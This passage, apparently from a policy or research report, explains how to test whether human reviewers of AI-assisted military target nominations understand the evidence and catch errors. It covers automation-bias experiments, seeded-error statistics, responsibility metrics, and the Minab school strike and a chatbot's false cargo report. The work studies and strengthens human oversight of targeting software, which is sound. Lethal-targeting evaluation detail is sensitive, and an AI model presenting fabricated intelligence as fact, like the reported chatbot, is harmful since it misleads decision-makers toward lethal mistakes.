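| What is present | How old is the newest image of the building? | Which sensor took the newest image? |
| What it means | What could have changed there since, without showing up in the evidence? | Does anything here contradict the label "weapons store"? |
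| What will probably happen next | Who is likely to be inside at the time of impact? | Will the bus have passed the gate before impact? |

A freeze gives the reviewer extra time to think, so the tester should not use the interrupted nomination to measure decision times. It also tests memory, so it penalizes a reviewer who sensibly reads the date off the screen each time instead of memorizing it. SPAM avoids this, but it adds a task to a shift that may already be full, and a slow answer can mean the reviewer was busy rather than ignorant. Both methods can also change what reviewers check, since most people will start checking the age of an image after two questions about it. Testers can limit this effect by drawing from a large pool of questions, and can run some sessions without questions to see whether asking them changes the decisions.

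Endsley compared the two methods in 2021, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. SAGAT detected differences between the conditions under study 94% of the time, and SPAM 64%. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent comparison would be useful. For a review station, the choice depends partly on what the test is meant to find out. Freezing the task is better for learning what the reviewer had in mind at the moment of approval, while asking questions as the task runs is better for learning whether they can get at the evidence in time.

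### Explaining the approval and predicting the software

In an explain-back task, the reviewer approves or rejects a nomination and then tells an examiner why. The examiner scores the account against the decision requirements: which cues the reviewer mentioned, what they concluded from each, which other explanation they considered, and what would have changed their mind. The last two are harder to answer by reading from the screen.

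Two examiners should score each account separately, and their raw agreement can flatter them. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose each examiner credits the reviewer with 80% of the items. They would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is only 0.5, and they probably need clearer scoring rules.

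Reviewers may fluently give reasons that they thought of only after deciding. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and readily justified choices they had never made. The examiner should therefore sometimes change a fact during the questioning ("suppose the loading stopped a month ago") and check whether the reviewer's conclusion changes. Reviewers who expect to be questioned may also study the evidence more carefully than usual, so the examiner should pick cases without warning, after the reviewer has decided them.

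Explain-back also reduces false confidence. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. A tester can likewise ask reviewers to rate their understanding from 0 to 100 before and after the explanation. The tester can then compare the first rating, which measures how well reviewers feel they understand, with their answers to the probes.

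The remaining method tests what the reviewer knows about the software. The tester shows the reviewer new cases without the software's output and asks whether the software would nominate the object and whether it would be right. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, as it is for approvals, so the tester should use a set in which about half the cases are failures and ask reviewers to explain their answers. This method misses failures that the tester doesn't know about, and practice with so many failures may make reviewers more suspicious of the software.

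### What an average hides

Suppose a tester freezes the simulation six times in a shift and asks ten questions each time, including one about the age of the imagery. One reviewer gets the age wrong every time but answers everything else correctly, scoring 54 out of 60, or 90%. A colleague also scores 90% but makes one mistake on each of six topics, so they are still right five times out of six on each of those.

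The average treats the two as equals. In the field, the first reviewer would approve an attack on any building that had changed hands since the last picture, and would do it every time. Their correct answers about the building's size, location and distance from the road can't make up for this, because none of them bears on who is inside now. A tester should instead set a minimum for each piece of knowledge on which a lawful attack depends. If $s_k$ is the share of correct answers on topic $k$ and $c_k$ is the minimum for that topic, the reviewer passes only if

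$$s_k \ge c_k \quad \text{for every critical topic } k.$$

There are also only six questions on each topic, so a reviewer who knows the age of the imagery just 61% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting all six right.

The answer key has to come from the simulated world, as it does in SAGAT, and some of the records in the simulation have to be wrong. If testers take the key from the database instead, they will mark a reviewer correct for answering "barracks" when the database lists a building as a barracks but it has since become a clinic.

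### Experiments on explanations and transparency

Developers often hope that explanations from the software will improve understanding. The best-known military experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016), had encouraging results. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant used three versions of the display. One showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added the projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

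Each version had eight missions, and in three of them the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display became more transparent, and the researchers found no increase in workload or response time.

This is good evidence that such displays can help. But the agent was wrong in 37.5% of the missions, and people who see that many mistakes have good reason to read its reasoning. At a station where 5% of nominations are wrong, they may stop reading it. Better choices are also only indirect evidence of understanding, since a participant may have learned to compare the plan with the commander's message without following the agent's reasoning.

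Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, found that people may ignore explanations altogether. Health care professionals worked with an artificial agent on a simulated triage task, with too little time and too few resources for all the patients. The researchers tried three divisions of labour that gave the agent different degrees of autonomy, and in each the agent could explain its decisions. The professionals made little use of the explanations during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the agent too much. Afterwards they called the explanations useful, so a programme office that relied on a questionnaire would have reported that the explanations worked. The professionals also felt less in control, and less responsible, when the consequences of a decision appeared much later.

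Even a reader who understands an explanation may not benefit from it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw the model's inner workings and others saw only its output. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. Participants who saw the workings were also worse at spotting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to look at. A prediction test for target reviewers therefore has to measure whether they can predict where the software will be wrong, which is a different skill from predicting its output.

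Two experiments from 2025 used large language models, which now help to write intelligence reports. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but did not make the answers more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues), a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

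The size of these effects may not carry over to officers reviewing a strike, whose training and stakes differ from those of online volunteers answering general questions. The results still suggest comparing designs by giving only some reviewers the explanation and measuring understanding and confidence separately, because an explanation that raises only confidence makes the station worse.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

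The methods so far test the person. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, proposes measures for the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures. He argues that a good track record is enough to justify trust when staff can check an output against the raw data, as they can when software labels an object as a tank. They cannot check a forecast of the enemy's intentions this way. A plan's outcome may not show how good the plan was either, because the best available plan can fail and a plan can succeed by coincidence. He therefore asks how well the arrangement fits the environment it operates in, under three headings.

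| Type of fit | Measures | A question about the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; anomaly and trend detection; representation of uncertainty; intelligibility | Does the station show current, relevant facts about the building, and can staff make sense of them? |
| Inferential | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value | Does "weapons store" explain the evidence better than "furniture depot", and is it strong enough to act on? |
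| Output and adaptability | Output quality; feedback responsiveness; capacity for reassessment | After a mistake, do staff and software correct the record and reconsider similar targets? |

Some of these come with a procedure. To score plausibility, staff list the competing hypotheses, including the possibility that nothing unusual is going on, and rate how well each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall (the share of genuine anomalies that set off an alarm):

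$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If ten buildings have changed use and the software raises twelve alarms, eight of them genuine, precision is 67%, recall is 80% and the F1 score is about 0.73. The F1 score gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed change. This is hard to defend in targeting, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a missed change may kill everyone in the building.

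Adaptive fit is about change over time, so staff would score all the measures again in each cycle and follow the trend, which a single round of SAGAT cannot provide. Inferential fit also covers whether anyone considered a second explanation, which the probes easily miss.

Most of the measures need work before a system could fail them, since Pfaff presents them as proposals and sets no passing scores. His measure of intelligibility depends on whether the output leads to what commanders and staff "would judge to be effective action", so a team that was confidently wrong could rate its own station highly. A tester could fix this by scoring intelligibility with probes and explain-back tasks.

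### The school in Minab

Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school in Minab from the Revolutionary Guard compound for years before the February strike, but what the people who approved the target knew about the age of their data is still disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US government had not directly accepted blame by July. In October, officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's investigation report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Nearly everything known about the decision therefore comes from unnamed officials.

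According to press reports collected in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a software tool not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery in use was seven years old. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

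The sources disagree about what the last reviewers could have known. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the target. But CNN's sources, cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for information that needed re-verification, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. One source said the information was "obviously old info."

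The freeze question "How old is the newest image of this building?" would separate these accounts. If the reviewers could not answer, they lacked a basic fact, and a clearer display or better training might have helped. If they knew and approved anyway, the next question is what they thought might have changed since the image was taken. Someone who answers "it could be anything by now" and still approves understands the evidence. The problem is then that they had too little time or were not free enough to refuse, and displaying the dates won't fix that.

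Questioning the final reviewer would not have revealed the 2019 note, because it never reached the station. To find such a gap, a tester has to plant a contradiction in one of the outlying databases during an exercise and see whether it reaches the person who approves.

The role of AI is also uncertain. The Pentagon was using Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff process targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that, according to officials familiar with the investigation, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that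 it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that nothing indicated a fault in its software.

If both statements are accurate, the users relied on a check that the manufacturer did not consider its job. In a prediction test before the war, a tester could have exposed this by asking users, "If this record were seven years out of date, would the software warn you?" and then loading such a record to check their answer.

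Palantir later developed tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag information that could disqualify a target. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the system does this recheck before it recommends anything. The tools may well catch some outdated records, but they can't retrieve a note from a database they aren't connected to, and reviewers who hear about the upgrade may check less themselves. The prediction test should be rerun after such a change, with some records that the new tools can check and some that they can't.

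### The report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the account relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command where the information originated responded to CNN. The account therefore has less independent support than the Minab case, where anyone can examine the satellite images.

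In this account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that CNN could not determine what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

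Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may fit the analyst, but it fits the officers less well. They apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had been involved, so they could not have been overtrusting it before then. Their problem was that they didn't know where the claim came from. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

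An explain-back task would have tested whether the analyst understood the evidence. An examiner would have asked which entry in the manifest named the material, which source linked it to a weapons program, and what else the material could be used for. An analyst who had read only the chatbot's conclusion would have had trouble answering. Asking the officers who received the report a live question, such as "Who identified the cargo, and from what?", would have been enough to show that they did not know. Asking how confident they were would not have revealed this, because the report's familiar format gave them good reason to say they were very confident.

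## Whether the reviewer catches wrong nominations

A reviewer who understands the evidence may still approve an attack on the wrong truck, so a tester also has to plant wrong nominations and count how many the reviewer approves.

The approval rate is easy to read off a station's log, but it doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches wrong nominations. In the shift of 200 nominations, 10 of them wrong, one reviewer might reject ten at random, while another rejects nine of the wrong ones and one right one. Both approve 95%, but the first lets an average of 9.5 wrong attacks go ahead and the second lets one through. A flawless reviewer would also approve 95%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

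### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers can use signal detection theory, a statistical theory, to distinguish a reviewer who checks nominations from one who guesses. The theory assumes that every nomination arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong nominations arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine and some correct nominations look odd.

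Let $H$ be the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, and $F$ the share of right ones. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two kinds of nomination in the reviewer's mind. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%. The reviewer is reluctant to reject if $c$ is positive and rejects readily if it is negative.

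| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Approval rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 5% (on average) | 5% | 95% | 0 | 1.64 |
| Checker | 9 of 10 | 1 of 190 | 95% | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| Cautious reviewer | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 86.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% (on average) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the two measures separate matters most when something has gone wrong. After a strike on a school, for example, reviewers may reject twice as many nominations and so catch more errors. But if they also reject more good targets, their $d'$ may not have changed, which would mean they have become more careful but no better at telling a school from a barracks. The commander may still want that extra care.

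The right criterion depends on how common wrong nominations are and how bad each mistake is. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the standard formula to autonomous weapons. Adapted to the review station, it tells the reviewer to reject when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong nomination as from a right one, where

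$$\beta^* = \frac{1-w}{w} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a right nomination}}{\text{cost of approving a wrong one}}$$

and $w$ is the share of nominations that are wrong. With $w$ at 5%, the first fraction is 19. If a commander regards a wrong attack as 19 times as bad as a lost target, $\beta^*$ is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If the commander regards it as 100 times as bad, the cautious reviewer in the table should reject far more readily. That reviewer would then catch about 97% of the wrong nominations but also turn down 39% of the right ones, or 74 legitimate targets in a shift. A tester has no business choosing that ratio. Until someone with authority has set it, the test can grade a reviewer's sensitivity but not the criterion.

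The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual correction is to add half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. But with 10 wrong nominations and 190 right ones, a reviewer who never rejects anything then gets a $d'$ of 1.1, which looks like modest skill. Testers should always publish the raw counts next to $d'$.

### Running a seeded-error test

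The tester turns each common error in the decision-requirements table, such as confusing two trucks that pass under a bridge, into a family of seeded errors, and pairs each wrong case with a matching right one. The errors in each family vary in how hard they are to find. For example, an out-of-date image might show its date in large type, show it only after a click, or have no date, so that the reviewer can find the error only by comparing the image with a newer one. If all the errors are easy, every reviewer will catch them, and the test can't distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones. The tester should also give the cases to a few experts with unlimited time and discard any error they can't find, because a reviewer could catch it only by luck.

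Reviewers must not know how many errors a shift contains, because someone who knows there are ten can relax after the tenth. The tester can vary the number between sessions and include some sessions with none. The share of errors should stay close to what reviewers will meet in service. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeding errors during real service would be more realistic, but it carries risks that a simulation doesn't.

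The tester then runs the same cases with the human alone, the machine alone, and both together. When working alone, reviewers get the raw video and reports without the software's box, label or score. Suppose they catch 48 of 60 seeded errors this way but only 36 when they see the nomination. The machine's suggestion has then led them to miss 12 more errors, and redesigning the screen might help them catch those. If they catch 36 both times, the errors are hard to see, and hiding the score won't help.

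The reviewer's list contains only targets the software nominated, so the machine alone would attack every wrong target on it. To compare the machine fairly with the human, the tester also needs objects that the software examined and passed over. Each of those counts as a rejection by the machine. The human and machine together should score better than either does alone, or there is little reason to combine them.

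The order of the aided and unaided runs can bias the comparison between them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. Reviewers should therefore do the unaided run first, with different but equally hard cases in each run, or a separate group should do each run.

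### How many errors to plant

A reviewer who catches all ten seeded errors in a shift has done well, but the result is weaker than it looks. Someone who misses 26% of such errors in the long run still has a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. If a reviewer misses none of $n$ errors, the upper limit on the true miss rate at 95% confidence is

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the reviewer catches every error in the test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 26% for 10 errors and just under 5% for 60. To allow one miss and still show a miss rate below 5%, the tester needs 93 errors.

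Presenting sixty errors at a rate of one wrong nomination in twenty takes 1,200 nominations, or six five-hour shifts for a single reviewer. Getting the same assurance for each of four kinds of error takes 24 shifts. Raising the share of errors to one in five would cut the six shifts to one and a half, but reviewers would soon notice the change.

Six reviewers could each judge ten errors in one day, and their results could be pooled. The pooled result would describe the group, however, and could hide one reviewer who misses every swapped truck. It would also provide less information than 60 independent errors, because a reviewer who catches one error is more likely to catch others. If the correlation between a reviewer's results is 0.1, the 60 errors provide about as much information as $60/(1+9\times0.1) \approx 32$ independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to 9%.

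### Experiments on automation bias

In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a wrong nomination, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. The officers who reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence on the Minab school would be an example of omission, if that account is true.

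There is little usable evidence from war on how often reviewers catch wrong nominations, so the evidence has to come mainly from experiments. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the systems that the United States, Ukraine and Israel reportedly use. They warned that people may not think critically enough about the systems' recommendations, and noted that outsiders can rarely tell what part the software played in a particular attack.

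Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered an acceptable solution, and that urgency makes this worse. In one of her examples, an operator has to decide quickly which Tomahawk missile in flight to divert to a new target. The task is similar to target review, but her paper is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring its size.

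Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman measured how software errors affect human decisions in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants worked on a "sensor to shooter" simulation, pairing enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some versions of the software only organized the information, and others recommended what to do. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct advice made people faster. At 80% reliability, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, while at 60% both reduced it. They concluded that if designers can't guarantee reliable recommendations, they should give users tools for inspecting the raw data. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Lyell and Coiera's review, and together they suggest that improving the software can make its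 remaining errors harder to catch.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practiced five times with feedback, and then classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The researchers also told participants whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

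People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. That may be right, but the curve also includes switches to correct suggestions, so it measures how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

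It's also unclear how much of the effect depends on the adviser being a machine. When the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, people switched most often for the human analyst. To find out whether the software is the cause, a tester can tell reviewers that some nominations came from a human colleague. But an approval that blindly defers to a colleague is no more substantive than one that blindly defers to software.

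### Cadets, students and crews

A follow-up by Kahn and colleagues gives reason to expect military personnel to perform differently from the public on this task. In May 2025, they ran Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were right in 77% of their practice rounds and the public in 52%. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public partly on the ground that nothing about the task gave reason to expect such a difference.

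The relevant comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Across all of these rounds, including those with correct advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the public followed it in 18.2% and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

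Even these figures probably understate the influence of wrong advice, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no correct answer to switch from. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer about 410 times among the public and 200 times among the cadets. The 143 and 20 switches that Kahn and colleagues counted would then be roughly 35% and 10% of those cases. This rough estimate suggests that the gap between the groups is wider than in the published percentages.

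Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the opposite error, in which people reject a machine that is right. They count the Vincennes shootdown as a case, saying the crew rejected the AEGIS system's correct identification of the airliner. The ship's tapes support this at least for the aircraft's altitude. In the experiment, the two groups refused correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of rounds. But the denominators match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those had correct advice. Taken literally, the figures would mean that people turned down nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, so their conclusion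 that cadets are just as averse as the public is shaky.

The cadets' advantage on wrong advice looks more reliable, but the study doesn't show what explains it. It may come from military training, or from timing, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. Also, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. After the researchers controlled for group, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

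*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, classified one of them from memory, and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. In both experiments, participants reversed themselves most of the time when it disagreed. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and a more humanlike virtual robot gained only modestly more trust. Because the robot's advice was random, the reversals made participants less accurate. For example, if someone's first answers are right 70% of the time, an answer they reverse for no reason has only a 30% chance of being right.

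Most of the difference between Holbrook's participants and the cadets is probably because only the cadets could check their answers. They had a guide to compare with the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. If this explanation is correct, a tester should expect the worst results on nominations whose evidence the reviewer can't reopen, and should seed errors in those nominations.

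In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a machine understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But few people would describe themselves that way, and a written comment can't show what the writer would have decided without the advice. The study also concerned moral advice, and someone who rejects a computer's advice on whether an attack is right may still accept without hesitation its identification of what is in a truck.

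None of these experiments put a trained crew at a working review station. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer sees the nomination first and may never form an independent view. The participants also worked for only a few minutes, received bad advice about half the time, and had nobody's life at stake. Real crews know more, but they also have months to get used to software that is nearly always right. The experiments can show a tester what to vary, such as the reliability of the software, the chance to check its advice, and the form of that advice, but testers have to measure the miss rate with the crews and station that will do the work.

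### How much the human changes the outcome

Douer and Meyer approach the problem from another side. Their responsibility quantification model, ResQu, asks what share of the outcome comes from the human and not from the machine. It measures this with entropy, the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. In general, writing $S$ for entropy,

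$$S(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Let $Y$ be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and $Z$ the final outcome, attack or no attack. The human's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{S(Z \mid Y)}{S(Z)}.$$

If the machine's output settles everything, the score is 0. If the outcome is independent of the machine, the score is 1.

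Suppose that the software examines 1,000 vehicles during the shift and nominates 200, and that the reviewer approves 190 of those and attacks nothing else. The chance that a given vehicle is attacked is 19%, which has an entropy of 0.70 bits. Once the software has made its nominations, no uncertainty remains about the 800 vehicles it passed over. The reviewer's 95% approval rate leaves 0.286 bits for each of the 200 nominated vehicles, or 0.057 bits averaged over all 1,000. The human's share of the entropy is therefore $0.057/0.70$, or about 8%.

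This calculation doesn't depend on which ten nominations the reviewer rejected, so the guesser and the checker both score 8%. The coin-flipper, who rejects half the nominations at random, scores 43%. Random rejections therefore count as contribution, and they can add more to the score than the checker's nine catches. The score is even less informative if a tester leaves out the vehicles that the software passed over. The software's output is then the same for every case, and anyone who rejects even one nomination scores 100%.

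Douer and Meyer designed the model to compare systems before anyone builds them, so they assume a rational operator who knows the software's abilities and acts on real evidence, which rules out random rejections. A tester can't assume this. One remedy is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a related measure that Douer and Meyer discuss. It gives the share of the uncertainty about one thing that knowing another removes. The checker's decisions remove 76% of the uncertainty about which nominations are wrong, while the guesser's remove none on average. To calculate this, the tester has to know the truth about every case, which is possible with seeded errors.

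The model does give a useful prediction for systems with competent operators. In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, the human's share drops below 20% once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the human, provided that both weigh the consequences of mistakes in the same way. The result is the same whether the human is in the loop or on the loop, but the model leaves out time, and those two arrangements differ most in their timing.

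*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were longer on average than good ones. An automatic classifier showed a red or green light for each item. The researchers set the students' own sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell defective items from good ones unaided, by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Each student judged 100 items with a weak classifier and 100 with a strong one, and the analysis used the second 50 from each set.

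| Student's $d'$ | Classifier's $d'$ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | $d'$ of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The predictions were close except when weak students had a strong classifier. These students should have left almost everything to the classifier, but they overrated their own ability and kept overruling it, so their $d'$ with its help was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone. A second experiment with 30 students found nearly the same excess, with the students' share at 43% against a predicted 12%. It also included an equally sensitive classifier that raised far more false alarms, flagging 65% of the good items. Students relied on this classifier much less, and their share rose to 85%, against a predicted 73%.

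Under a rule that demanded a high human share, the weak students would have received credit for making the decisions worse. A programme office would also be tempted to meet the target by making the software less accurate. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. At the review station this could be a second sensor, a call to a unit that can see the road, or the knowledge that the baker's van always parks by the barracks at six. A reviewer who has only the software's cropped picture will add less as the software improves.

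## Whether the reviewer can refuse or wait

A reviewer who notices that the software has confused two trucks can stop the attack only if the station makes that possible and the commander allows it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, likewise examines the organization, the user and the technical design as sources of automation bias. A tester therefore has to examine both the interface and the chain of command.

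### What happens after each response

A station can offer up to six responses to a nomination. For each one, the tester checks what the system does next.

| Response | What the system should do | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Release the weapon, or send the approval to whoever releases it | The approval stays valid after the evidence has changed |
| Reject | Stop the attack and keep a record of the decision | The software nominates the same truck again a minute later |
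| Defer | Hold fire and bring the case back with any new information | The case disappears, or the attack goes ahead when the timer runs out |
| Ask for more evidence | Send the request and show the reply next to the nomination | The window closes before any reply could arrive |
| Pass upward | Give a superior the evidence and the reviewer's doubts | The superior sees only the software's score |
| Abort after release | Turn the weapon away and confirm that it has turned | The screen shows "aborted" when the station has only sent the command |

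If the software can nominate a rejected target again, even a good reviewer may eventually approve a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer rejects a given wrong nomination 80% of the time, and the software presents it three times. If each decision is independent, the chance of three rejections is $0.8^3$, or 51%, so about half of these errors would end in an attack. A reviewer who remembers the target will do better than this, but a colleague on the next shift won't have seen it before.

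At the imaginary review station, where unanswered nominations lapse, deferring is the same as rejecting unless the station reopens the case.

### Consent and exception

If the reviewer doesn't respond, an "in the loop" system does not attack, while an "on the loop" system goes ahead. Human-factors researchers call these default rules management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

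Suppose the reviewer doesn't answer a tenth of the right nominations and a tenth of the wrong ones among the shift's 200. The reviewer rejects 80% of the remaining wrong nominations and 10% of the remaining right ones, like the cautious reviewer in the earlier example.

| Default | Wrong attacks per shift | Right targets lost per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Exception | 2.8 | 17.1 |

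Of the 20 unanswered nominations, 19 are right and one is wrong, so switching from consent to exception gains 19 legitimate targets and adds one wrong attack. On these figures, a commander who considers a wrong attack more than 19 times as bad as losing a legitimate target should choose consent.

Requiring consent stops the system from acting when the person says nothing, but it does not help if the person agrees without knowing what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They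 did particularly badly with the second kind of conflict, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

A strike approval can have the same problem. A reviewer may think they are approving an attack on one truck when the approval also lets the munition select another vehicle if the truck has gone. The station should show everything an approval permits, and some test cases should include an extra permission that the reviewer ought to refuse.

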